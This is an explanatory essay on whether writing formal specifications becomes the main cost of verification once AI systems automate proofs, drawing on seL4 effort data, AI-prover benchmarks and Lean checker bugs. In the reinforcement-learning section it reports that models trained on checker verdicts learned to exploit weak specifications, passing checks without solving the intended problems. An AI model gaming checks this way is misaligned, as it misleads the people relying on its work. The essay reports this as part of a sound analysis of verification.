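# Specification writing as the remaining cost of formal verification once proofs are automated

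## What is written, proved and reviewed when a program is verified

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to show that a program or a chip does what a written specification requires. Unlike a test, which tries the program on one input, a proof covers every input. Researchers have verified an operating-system kernel, seL4, and a C compiler, CompCert, this way, but most software teams have never tried it, largely because the proofs took specialists years. AI systems now find many such proofs, and a common argument is that the hard and costly part will therefore be stating correctly what the program or chip should do. Judging that argument requires knowing what work goes into a verification, and a function that sorts a list of numbers is small enough to show nearly all of it.

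### Specifying a sort

A requirement is a description of what people want in ordinary language, and it can be as short as one line, such as "given a list of integers, return it sorted." A specification restates the requirement in a formal language, precisely enough that any given program either meets it or does not. Edsger Dijkstra, in *A position paper on Software Reliability*, described the specification as a contract between the program's composer and its user that fixes what running the program achieves but not how the program achieves it.

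Tests are specifications too, just very thin ones. In Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), the example is a test which demands that Max([1, 3, 2]) return 3. A function that returns the largest distance from zero passes it, though the same function gives 5 for [1, −5]. More tests narrow the field of wrong programs without closing it. Closing it takes a statement about all inputs, and for sorting the obvious statements turn out to be too loose. Gernot Heiser (2025), in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a post on his blog microkerneldude, adds the conditions one at a time. Call the input A and the output R:

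| The specification so far | A wrong answer to sort([1, 0, 1]) that still passes |
|---|---|
| R is a list of integers, as long as A | [1, 0, 1], the input untouched |
| ... and each element of R is at least as large as the one before it | [0, 1, 2], from a program that just counts up from zero |
| ... and every element of R occurs in A | [0, 0, 1] |
| ... and every integer occurs equally often in R and in A | none: only [0, 1, 1] is left |

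A common mistake in specifying a sort is to require only that the output be in ascending order. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* gives this as the standard example, with a one-line loop that meets the specification by writing the number i into position i.

Even this simple specification is easy to get wrong. Heiser mistakenly says that the conditions up to and including membership would be enough if the numbers in the input were all different. Given [3, 1, 2], a program could satisfy them by returning [1, 1, 1], which has the right length, never descends and contains only numbers from the input. Each element would also have to be larger than the one before. Heiser leaves the condition about equal numbers of copies in English because, he says, he would probably get the formal version wrong.

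A counting function can express the condition that R and A contain the same numbers equally often, as in the course notes of the University of Maryland. Let count(k, L) be 0 if the list L is empty; otherwise it is the count for the rest of the list, plus 1 if the first element equals k. The condition is then that count(k, R) = count(k, A) for every integer k. This implies the conditions on length and membership, so those can be dropped. The specification then needs only this clause and one stating that R is in ascending order.

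This specification completely describes the result of sorting plain integers. But someone who sorts customer records by age may want customers of the same age to keep their earlier order, which requires another clause. The specification is too weak for that user without the clause, because it accepts behaviour they would call wrong. Adding the clause makes it too strong for a user who doesn't care about that order, because it then rejects good sorting programs. Neither version limits running time, so a program that takes a century to sort a thousand numbers can satisfy either.

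### Proving it, with two styles of tool

Insertion sort meets the specification. It takes the first element off the list, sorts the rest by the same method, and puts the element back in front of the first number that is at least as large. Hillel Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, sketches the usual argument for the ordering clause. An empty list is in order. Inserting an element into an ordered list, after all the smaller numbers and before all the larger ones, keeps the list in order. By induction, the sorted result is in order for lists of any length. A separate short induction proves the counting clause, since each insertion adds one copy of one number and removes nothing.

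A formal proof needs more detail than a mathematician would usually give. Each step must be small enough to follow from a rule of the logic, with nothing left to common sense. Wayne points out that even a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c must be proved, explicitly assumed, or taken from a library where somebody has already proved it.

In practice, people split the work by function and give each function a contract, which consists of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. The inserting step needs a precondition because inserting 3 into [5, 1] by the rule above gives [3, 5, 1], which is out of order. Its precondition is that the list is already in order, and its postcondition is that the result is in order and contains the old elements plus one copy of the new one. Someone proving a property of the whole sort can then rely on this contract and ignore the code for the inserting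 step. Programs with loops also need an inductive invariant, a property that holds when the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves.

Two styles of tool are used to verify programs. In a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, the specification is typically a theorem about the program. A person guides the proof by writing a script of commands, called tactics, each of which settles the current goal or splits it into smaller ones, and the machine fills in details and checks the proof. Verifiers such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and SPARK (a subset of Ada) need less guidance. The programmer writes contracts and invariants in the code, the tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas that must hold, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver such as Microsoft's Z3 tries to prove them.

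When the solver fails, the code may be wrong, or the solver may only need a hint. In a tutorial on selection sort, the Dafny project (2023) shows the verifier reporting an out-of-range index in a program that never reads or writes outside its array. Adding an invariant that a certain position stays below the array's length removes the error. Heiser regards automatic tools as relatively cheap where they work but very limited in the complexity of the specifications they can handle. Automatic tools and proof assistants now also overlap. Slides from Lean (2026) list generators of proof obligations that work inside the proof assistant, including Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean.

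### Why an untrusted proof is safe to accept

Suppose a stranger sends a file that supposedly contains a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, splits the problem of believing it into two questions. The first is whether the file is a derivation in the stated logic, which is a formal question that a machine can answer. The second is whether the theorem it derives means what the stranger claims. This question is informal, and no machine can settle it, because it involves comparing the formal statement with an idea in somebody's head.

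A proof checker settles the formal question. It is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. It does no searching and uses no heuristics, so it makes no difference whether a specialist spent a year on the proof or a language model produced it on the four-hundredth attempt. If a step is wrong, the checker rejects the proof, and only the time spent is lost.

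This works only if people have good reason to trust the checker, so its designers keep it small. *QED at Large* (2020) and other surveys discuss this principle as the de Bruijn criterion. Robin Milner's LCF system of the 1970s followed it using a method that many proof assistants still use. As *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) explains, the programming language treats "theorem" as a protected data type, and only a small kernel of code can create values of that type. Tactics lie outside the kernel, so a faulty tactic can waste a user's time but can't make the system accept an invalid proof. According to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, the kernel of one such system, HOL Light, has fewer than 500 lines, few enough for people to check by hand.

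Many tools lack this protection. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) lists 27 provers in an appendix, and most have no such kernel. Users of solver-based verifiers usually have to trust both the solver and the translation into formulas.

The protection, where it exists, lets programs accept proofs from people who may be hostile. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel. Users who want the kernel to run their own small programs, in a format called eBPF, may have to show that a safety condition holds. They supply a proof certificate, and the checker examines it. The researchers proved in Lean that the checker is correct for every certificate a user might send, even when memory allocation fails. They still have to trust other parts, including the program that prints the checker as C code.

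Checkers do have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers issued two fixes within a week for faults that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of False, from which any statement follows. Lean's release note of 22 July covers a fault that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The release note of 28 July covers one that Ramana Kumar found, which was worse because it defeated even the procedure that the developers recommend for suspicious proofs. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have that fault, but it had a different one, since fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs.

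That result is uncomfortable for anyone who accepts proofs from AI systems, and the Lean reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones for this purpose. The principle still holds, because the fault was in one fixed program and repairing it protects every proof checked afterwards. People can also add further checkers and verify those. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a complete checker for Lean in Lean itself, ran it over the whole mathematical library mathlib with a 20 to 50 per cent loss of speed, and proved parts of the kernel correct.

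### Why nothing comparable checks the specification

For high-risk cases, the Lean developers offer a tool named comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. The tool then builds an untrusted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. One of the remaining assumptions listed in the manual is that the person wrote the statement correctly.

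Engineers call the two activities verification and validation. Barry Boehm distinguished them in 1984 with two questions that lecturers at UC Irvine repeat: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. In the narrower sense used for proofs, verification shows that the system meets its specification, and validation checks, by any means, that the specification expresses what people wanted. Review is the part of validation that people do by reading. For example, if the sort was for a scoreboard with the highest score on top, a correct proof of ascending order would verify the program against the wrong specification.

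Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example where the room for error is less obvious. A user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], dropping any number that appeared twice. Both readings have a clean specification and an easy proof. Logic alone cannot determine which one the user meant, and Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness.

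The Dafny tutorial contains a specification for sorting that, apparently by accident, does not require the output to be sorted. It has the two clauses from above, order and equal numbers of copies. It defines a stretch of the array a, from position left up to position right, as ordered if a[i−1] ≤ a[i] for every i with 0 < left ≤ i < right. The postcondition applies this definition to the whole array, where left is 0. Since 0 < 0 is false, no i qualifies, and the order clause holds vacuously for every array. A program that leaves its input unchanged also satisfies the clause about copies, so it meets the whole specification.

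Dafny correctly accepted the program, because it meets the formula as printed. The tutorial notes that verification still succeeds without the invariant about order, and presents this as a sign of how good the automation is, but it was a clue that the formula was wrong. With the intended definition (left < i < right), the proof would fail with the tutorial's invariants, because they allow the loop to reach [5, 1] with the 5 already in its final place. Finding the error required a person to compare the formula with the idea of a sorted array, and no checker helps with that comparison.

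People can check specifications mechanically by running them against example inputs and outputs, or by proving that two independently written versions agree. Running the tutorial's ordering clause on [2, 1] would have exposed its error at once. These checks are useful, but each compares the specification with another formal object that somebody had to judge correct. Pollack allows that the gap may narrow over time, because once a community has agreed on formal definitions of its basic notions, new statements built from them raise fewer doubts about meaning. "Sorted" could be such a notion, given a good shared library.

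He also says that a reader can skip the proof and its intermediate lemmas, but must read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions the proof leaves open. These, together with the checker and the hardware and other software underneath, make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean.

The list of assumptions is longer for a real system than for a sorting program. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says the proof assumes that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, and that devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions, which they consider far more likely to cause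 trouble than the proof checker.

Verifying a program takes four kinds of work. Proof search finds a proof of a statement that someone has already written down. Invariant discovery finds the properties needed to complete a proof about loops or long-running systems. Specification writing turns a requirement into a formal statement. In review, people read that statement and its assumptions to check whether they match what was wanted. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean and then proved the result correct. He is Lean's chief architect and so not a neutral source, but he also wrote that nobody had expected this to be possible yet. If proofs like that come to take little effort, is specification writing the work that remains? And if a language model drafts the specification too,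 does that work go away, or do people end up trusting something else?

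## Where the effort went in hand-made proofs, and what follows if proofs become free

Whether specification writing would be the work that remains depends partly on how much of the work it was before. The usual argument has five steps:

1. The effort of verifying a system divides into writing the specification, finding invariants, finding proofs, and reviewing the specification.
2. In the projects people have finished, invariants and proofs took most of the effort.
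3. AI systems will do that part at little cost.
4. They will not cut the cost of specification and review at the same rate.
5. So specification and review will become the limit on what people can verify.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann has made a version of this argument. Finished projects can show whether invariants and proofs took most of the effort and how much work would have been left without them, although they can't show what AI systems will do.

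Specification can become a larger share of the work without taking any longer. Suppose a verification takes ten months, one for the specification and nine for the proof. If the proof no longer takes any time, the specification goes from a tenth of the work to all of it, but it still takes one month, and the project takes a tenth of the time. Total spending on specifications could still rise, because cheaper verification would lead people to verify more systems, and people who can write specifications might then be scarce. For any one system, the specification would take more work only if people asked more of it, or if they had been doing part of the specification work during the proof, and both of these turn out to matter.

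### What the seL4 team spent

The best record of effort comes from seL4, a microkernel that had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. The team described seL4 at three levels. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and a translator generated it from a prototype written in Haskell. The third level is the C code of the kernel itself.

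Two refinement proofs connect the levels. A refinement proof shows that the more abstract description allows everything the more detailed one does. The design proof connects the abstract specification to the executable one, and the code proof connects the executable one to the C code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported the effort for each part:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
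| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | about 2 |
| C code | about 0.2 |
| Abstract specification | about 0.33 (4 months) |
| Executable specification (setting up the translator) | 0.25 (3 months) |
| Proof tools, libraries and other groundwork | about 9 |
| Design proof | 8 |
| Code proof | under 3 |

Only 11 of the 20 person-years usually quoted for the seL4 proof were specific to seL4. Work on invariants took 80 per cent of the effort in the design proof, or about 6.4 person-years, which is more than half of the 11.

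The team proved over 150 invariants. One of them concerns capabilities, tokens that give their holder a right. If a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Such properties take a lot of work to prove because code anywhere in the kernel could break them. If the kernel keeps a list of threads to run, the team has to show that the list's own code keeps it in order and that no other kernel code damages it by writing through a stray pointer. A team at UCLA had the same problem when it tried to verify a Unix kernel in the late 1970s. According to Klein and colleagues, that team finished 90 per cent of its specification and 20 per cent of its proofs in five person-years, and concluded that reasoning about invariants dominated the proof effort.

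So proof and invariants did take most of the effort in seL4. The abstract specification took about 3 per cent of the effort spent on the specification and the kernel-specific proofs together. These figures are rough, conservative estimates. A later paper, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014), marks which numbers came from counting every contributor's effort week by week, and none of the numbers above did. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, while the parts in the table add up to less than 23. Neither breakdown has an entry for review, which is one of the four kinds of work in the argument.

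### How much free proofs would have left

Excluding the nine person-years spent on tools and libraries, which a later project could reuse, the abstract specification and the proofs specific to seL4 took 11.33 person-years. If the proofs and their invariants had taken no effort, only the 0.33 person-years for the specification would have remained, a 34-fold reduction.

If the prototype and the executable specification also count as specification work, the total is 0.33 + 2 + 0.25 + 11, or about 13.6 person-years. About 2.6 person-years would have remained if the proofs had taken no effort, only a 5-fold reduction.

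There is a good case for counting the prototype, because the designers used it to work out how the kernel should behave, starting from informal requirements. Without it, writing the abstract specification might have taken much more than four months. The case against is that every kernel needs designing, whether or not it is verified. Klein and colleagues argue that the prototype saved money. The prototype and C code together took 2.2 person-years, whereas a standard formula based on code size predicts 4, and a team in Karlsruhe had needed about 6 for a comparable kernel.

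The 34-fold saving is the relevant figure for adding verification to a settled design, and the 5-fold saving is the relevant one for building a new verified kernel. Apart from the proofs and tools, seL4 took about 2.8 person-years, including the C code, which is less than the formula predicts for an ordinary kernel with no proof. The abstract specification was only about an eighth of that, and design was most of the rest. Had the proofs taken no effort, specification would have been the main work left in seL4 only if "specification" includes deciding what to build.

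Automating proofs would also save less effort on a second kernel. Klein and colleagues expected a similar new kernel to take about 8 person-years, including 6 for verification, because the team had already learned how to do it. Automation would reduce the total to somewhat over 2 person-years.

Proof also accounts for much of the effort of changing a verified kernel. The team spent one day designing and building a new system call that combined existing ones, then up to a week adjusting the proof. Adding single-use capabilities for replies affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel and took about a person-year to re-verify. Automating proofs might therefore matter even more for maintaining verified software than for producing it the first time.

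### What the proofs did for the specification

The specification changed after the team had written it, but these calculations assume it was already finished. The design proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input or an operation whose side effects broke an invariant elsewhere. The team made the rest to simplify the proof.

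The code proof led to another 78 changes to the two specifications. Of these, 44 were for convenience, and 34 added restrictions that users of the kernel ought to know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers. The proof also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, mostly typos, misreadings of the specification and missed updates. The design proof had already exposed the deeper problems.

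The four months produced a first draft of the specification, and some of the work of correcting it is counted in the eight person-years for the design proof. The published breakdown doesn't separate that work, but the estimated saving is sensitive to it. If, for illustration, it took a tenth of the eight person-years, about 1.1 person-years of work would remain once proofs are automated, instead of 0.33, and the saving would drop from 34-fold to 10-fold.

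An automatic prover could take over part of this as well. It can't prove a false statement either, but it may discover the problem much sooner than a person would. When a proof fails because two descriptions disagree, though, somebody has to decide which one is wrong. On seL4 the proof team discussed changes with the kernel's designers, and Klein and colleagues say they could not have finished in time without being able to do so. Changes made for convenience also alter what is proved, so somebody has to judge whether each difference matters to users.

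The design proof exposed errors because it compared two descriptions developed partly independently. It would have missed any mistake that both shared. Klein and colleagues concede that the specification can still be wrong, but point out that it is a third the size of the C code, in comparable notation, and easier to reason about.

Later work on seL4 shows how hard it can be to separate specification from proof. The team wanted to prove confidentiality, meaning that information can't flow from one component to another unless the system's rules allow it. The abstract specification had left some choices open, which normally gives programmers useful freedom. But if a specification permits either of two outcomes, code can meet it and still leak a secret by using that secret to choose between them. The team therefore had to rewrite the specification so that it settled every such choice visible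 to programs.

Klein and colleagues counted 40.7 person-months of work on confidentiality. The new proofs took 20.4, a change to the scheduler took 1.8, and the other 18.5 were spent making the specification deterministic and repairing the existing proofs to match. Automating the proofs would have left about 2 person-months of work if nearly all of those 18.5 were repairs, or about 20 if nearly all were specification work. It could therefore have reduced the effort by a factor of anywhere from 2 to more than 20.

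Two other efforts in the same account show how much the proportions vary. Proving integrity, the property that nobody can change data without authorisation, took only 7.4 person-months, because the team could do it without changing the abstract specification. A more abstract description of the kernel, in terms of who holds which capabilities, took 7.2 person-months to write and 17.2 to connect to the rest of the verification by proof. Specification was 30 per cent of that effort, ten times its share in the original project, so eliminating the proof work would have reduced the total by a factor of only 3.4. These later figures come from the week-by-week counting, so they are more reliable than the original ones.

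### Why size matters

The 3 per cent share may be due to how large and interconnected seL4's specification was. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues examined 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large developments, and found that proof length grows with the square of the statement's size. In *Productivity for proof engineering* (2014), Staples, Jeffery and colleagues had already found that proof effort grows in proportion to proof length.

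Taken together, these findings suggest that doubling a specification quadruples the proof effort. Writing it presumably takes only about twice as long. If S is the size of the specification, let writing cost aS and proving cost bS². Free proofs then cut the total by a factor of

(aS + bS²) / aS = 1 + (b/a)S

The saving is larger for larger specifications. It was 34-fold for seL4 on the narrow count, so it would be only about 4-fold for a specification a tenth of the size if the relation held exactly.

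The relation between the size of a statement and the size of its proof probably doesn't hold exactly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that researchers measured a statement's size by counting the distinct definitions it uses, and that the relation is usually much weaker unless they leave out definitions that never appear in the proof. A wider study of Isabelle's public archive found a good fit for only about 50 of some 200 entries, though software verification was the best represented subject among those that fit. Nobody had yet shown that the size of individual lemmas tracks the size of a whole specification, and Klein and colleagues offer no formula for predicting costs.

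Even a rough version of the relation would affect how people write specifications, because teams have a reason to leave things out if every added definition makes the proof much longer. If proofs were automated, teams could specify more, such as behaviour after errors. The specification would then take longer to write and review than it does now. This extra work would be optional, and it would give a stronger guarantee.

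Line counts from other systems also suggest that seL4's proportions are not universal. Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, collected figures for six verified systems in his post on microkerneldude. Sizes are in thousands of lines, and the last column is calculated from his numbers:

| System | Style of tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Specification as a share of specification plus proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
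| seL4 | proof assistant | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 3% |
| CertiKOS | proof assistant | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 1% |
| SeKVM | proof assistant | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 7% |
| Ironclad | automatic verifier | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 10% |
| "XXX" (unnamed) | automatic verifier | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 11% |
| "YYY" (unnamed) | automatic verifier | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 17% |

Heiser made the table to criticize the common practice of comparing systems by lines of proof per line of code. He calls that ratio meaningless because it ignores how much each specification requires. He also warns that six systems are very few. Even so, the two styles of tool differ in the table. Where a solver does much of the proving, people write less proof, and the specification is a larger part of what they write.

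The seL4 team wrote specification and proof at about the same rate, roughly 1,200 lines a month, so line counts there reflect the relative effort of each. Line counts may not track effort on other projects, but if they did, automating proofs would cut effort nearly 70-fold on CertiKOS and only about 6-fold on YYY.

Heiser says seL4's proof is long because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else. If engineers can split a system into independent parts, each part has a smaller specification, and by the quadratic relation the total proof should be much shorter. He calls this argument greatly over-simplified, because the parts need their own specifications and somebody must prove that they work together. But it is consistent with the table. A microkernel is close to the best case for the claim that proofs take most of the effort, and more modular software may gain less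 from free proofs.

### What practitioners find hard

All the measured hours above come from one group's work on one kernel and its extensions. The nine projects that Staples and colleagues studied all belong to the seL4 effort, and Heiser's table has no hours. The only wider evidence is practitioners' own accounts. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people from 17 institutions who apply verification, and analysed 29 of the interviews.

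Twelve of the 29 named doing the proof as one of the hardest parts. This supports the idea that proof takes most of the effort, though they counted moving back and forth between specification, annotations and proof as part of it. Many also said that specifications are hard to write. Seven cited expressing requirements formally, and five cited making a specification strong enough to be useful but weak enough to prove. One said, "Transcribing the user intent is [...] the bottleneck." Brugger and colleagues were surprised to find that specification was the bottleneck in some cases.

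Some of the interviews also support the idea that the effort of proof keeps specifications small. Five participants described simplifying the problem when a proof failed or ran too slowly, which could mean dropping requirements from the specification. Specifications were also difficult to check, and one participant found them harder to understand than the code.

These are counts of interviewees who raised a subject, not of hours or projects. The sample also leans towards research. Of the 30 interviewees, 21 worked in the academic or public sector, 14 were students, mostly doctoral, and 17 helped develop the tools they used. But 27 of the interviews covered work in an industrial setting.

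Specification took 3 per cent of the effort on seL4, but it can still be the bottleneck for other projects. The seL4 team was designing its own kernel, so the people who knew what it should do were close at hand. Figures from finished projects are also biased, because teams that couldn't agree on what their system should do are unlikely to have got as far as a proof. Eleven of the 29 participants said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or of little use without them, and Mike Dodds of the verification firm Galois doubts that most software has a specification to begin with. If automated proofs make it practical to verify such software, seL4's four months will be a poor guide to how long its specifications will take.

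## Proof search: how much of it machines now do

The usual argument depends on AI systems finding proofs at little cost. They now do so for small, self-contained programs. The evidence is thinner for larger programs, and much of it comes from companies that make provers.

Proof search starts from a statement somebody has already written, which the prover may not change. Some benchmarks fix the code along with the specification. Others let the model write the code as well as the proof, so it can pick whichever program is easiest to prove correct. Scores from the two kinds of benchmark aren't directly comparable.

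### The propose-and-check loop

AI provers usually work in a loop. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes a very simple one. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for having a model write verified code from a formal specification. A script sends the model a file containing the specification, with holes where the code and proof should go. The model returns text for each hole. The script searches this text for known tricks, such as the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a file with a proof missing. It then puts the text into the file and runs the checker. If the checker finds errors, the script sends them to the model, which tries again, up to five times on most tasks.

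Small changes to this loop greatly increase the share of tasks solved. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 423 of the benchmark's Lean tasks. In the original loop, with its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent, hardly more than the 22.5 per cent that GPT-5 had solved a year earlier. Yao then turned reasoning on, kept all earlier attempts in one conversation, and added a tool for searching mathlib. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3 per cent of the tasks when allowed ten model calls per task, and 95.0 per cent when allowed fifty.

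The ten-call run cost about $65 at list prices, or 15 cents a task, assuming providers don't charge for rereading earlier parts of a conversation. Fifty calls used about twice as many tokens. Some late successes came after long periods with little progress. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the model had solved 20 after twenty calls, 42 after thirty and 54 after fifty. Yao suggests the model may have stuck with its first strategy for too long. A low score after a few calls is a poor measure of what a model can prove.

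When a goal is too large to prove in one go, a prover can split it into lemmas. It writes an outline of the proof with "sorry" in place of each lemma's proof, then works on the lemmas separately. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, built a system that does this and repairs failed attempts. On a small pilot set, it raised the success rate from 46.2 to 69.2 per cent with the same underlying model. But splitting doesn't always help. In Yao's design, one model directs several others and builds on their partial proofs. With fifty calls, it solved 67.8 per cent of the 423 tasks, far fewer tasks than the plain loop solved. A later version used fewer tokens on problems of medium difficulty, but the plain loop still did better on the hardest ones.

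Developers can also use the checker's results to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a reward. A proof checker is a convenient source of reward because it can assess each attempt automatically, without human labels. Tan trained open models on Dafny tasks this way, and the average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. Some of that gain was spurious, because the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, training raised the success rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

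This is the sorting program that counts up from zero, found by a machine. A programmer who noticed that a specification allowed such a program would probably report the gap, but training on the verdict alone rewards the model for exploiting it. Better proof search therefore makes a weak specification more dangerous than it was when people wrote the code and proofs, because a shortcut that technically meets the specification is often the easiest solution to prove.

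### Benchmark scores from 2024 to 2026

In DafnyBench, an early benchmark, models must supply the missing proof annotations for 782 programs that come with specifications. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68 per cent. Bursuc and colleagues got 89 per cent from Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, and at least one of the models they tried solved 96 per cent, which left the benchmark little room to measure further progress.

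Their own benchmark is much larger, with 12,504 specifications (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean). They drew the tasks from older benchmarks, programming puzzles and the documentation of mathematical software, and often used language models to translate them between languages. The model being tested writes both the code and the proof. At launch, the best single model solved 67.5 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9 per cent in Verus and 17.9 per cent in Lean. The share of tasks solved by at least one of the nine models was 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. On the 423 Lean tasks that Yao later used, the nine models together had solved about 31 per cent, while GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent.

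*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scores proofs and specifications separately, so the two can be compared. It contains 189 small problems in Lean, each with a description, a reference program, a reference specification and tests. It scores code by running the tests, and Lean checks the proofs. It compares each specification with the reference, by proof where possible and otherwise by checking that the specification accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. In one problem, the program removes the element at position k of an array, so k must be smaller than the array's length. If a model instead requires k to be smaller than the length minus one, its specification is too weak, because a program could satisfy it and still mishandle the last element.

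OpenAI's o3 was the best general-purpose model in the original tests. Later results for code and proof are much higher, though the measures differ somewhat:

| Task | o3 in 2025, one try | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.6% | 96.3% (GPT-5.4, with the specification supplied and a proof required) |
| Specification | 52.3% | – (both later tests supplied the specification) |
| Proof | 4.9% | 96.8% (Aristotle: 84.7% proved, 12.2% disproved) |

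The proof score comes from Harmonic, the company that makes Aristotle. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, reported that the system proved 160 of the statements and disproved 23 by finding counterexamples. In those 23 cases, the reference program didn't meet the reference specification. This is useful feedback, as Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* points out, since either the program or the specification must be wrong. But because the 96.8 per cent score includes these disproofs, 85 per cent is the better figure for proofs found.

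Logical Intelligence, another company, claims a perfect score on VERINA in *Aleph Prover*. If Harmonic's counterexamples are right, nobody can prove all 189 statements as they stood, so the perfect score must either include disproofs or come from a corrected set. Yao's result is better independent evidence because it comes from a university thesis and a general-purpose model. GPT-5.4 wrote code and proved it correct for 182 of the 189 problems, although it could avoid the faulty reference programs by writing its own.

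Neither Harmonic nor Yao asked a model to write specifications, so their results can't show whether that task became easier too. VERINA's original tests for specifications may also have been too lenient. *VeriScale* (2026) added stricter tests, which lowered the models' average scores, in relative terms, by about 11 per cent for code and 24 per cent for specifications.

Between May and December 2025 the proof score rose by about 80 percentage points, more than either of the other scores could have risen. The most likely explanation is that the checker reports after every failed attempt that the proof is wrong, and usually where, so the prover can revise it. Ye and colleagues had already raised the best proof score to 20.1 per cent by allowing 64 rounds of revision. A model drafting a specification gets no such feedback unless somebody has already written a reference or tests to compare it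 with.

Results on a harder benchmark, VeriContest, seem to suggest that proof is still far from automated. It uses problems from programming competitions, with specifications and proofs in Verus. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) quotes scores for GPT-5.5 of 92.18 per cent on code, 48.31 per cent on specifications and 13.95 per cent on proofs, and calls proof the bottleneck. The benchmark's own paper, *VeriContest* (2026), gives somewhat higher scores for code (97.51 per cent) and specifications (57.16 per cent). But the benchmark's main scores allow only one attempt per task. By that measure, VERINA's proof score was 4.9 per cent seven months before Aristotle settled nearly all of its statements. VeriContest's proofs may be harder to automate, but single-attempt scores can't show whether they are.

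### Programs that pass their tests but have no proof

Developers normally check a model's code with tests, and a test suite can easily miss a rare error. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, illustrate this with a simple calculation. If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, and a tester draws k inputs independently at random, the chance that it passes every test is

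(1 − ε)^k

If a program fails on one input in 10,000, a thousand tests will all pass about 90 per cent of the time. Java's standard binary search contained an error of this kind for nearly a decade. The search added two positions to find their midpoint, and the sum overflowed only for arrays larger than anyone had tested.

Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often a model could prove programs correct or incorrect, rather than only test them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for all 189 VERINA problems, and 142 passed the tests. The model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each of those correct and, if they failed, 50 more to prove that the program violated its specification. It proved 29 correct and refuted none, which left 113 undecided. GPT-5.1 proved 35 correct and left 101 undecided. On VeriBench, a second set of 153 Lean tasks, each model proved only one program correct.

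These proof rates of 15 and 19 per cent are far below Yao's 96 per cent on the same VERINA problems, but both the models and the conditions differed. Amrollahi and colleagues limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, which probably left too little room for long proofs or much reasoning. They also fixed the program before the proof search began, whereas Yao's model could rewrite the program when a proof got stuck. Anyone using the more restrictive setup will face the gap between tests and proofs, but it is poor evidence of what models can't prove. The undecided programs may well be correct. Amrollahi and colleagues think this is more likely than the models having missed counterexamples, because the tasks are so simple.

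### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The conjecture is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked with the company's model, Claude, for about six weeks. The proof consists of some 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

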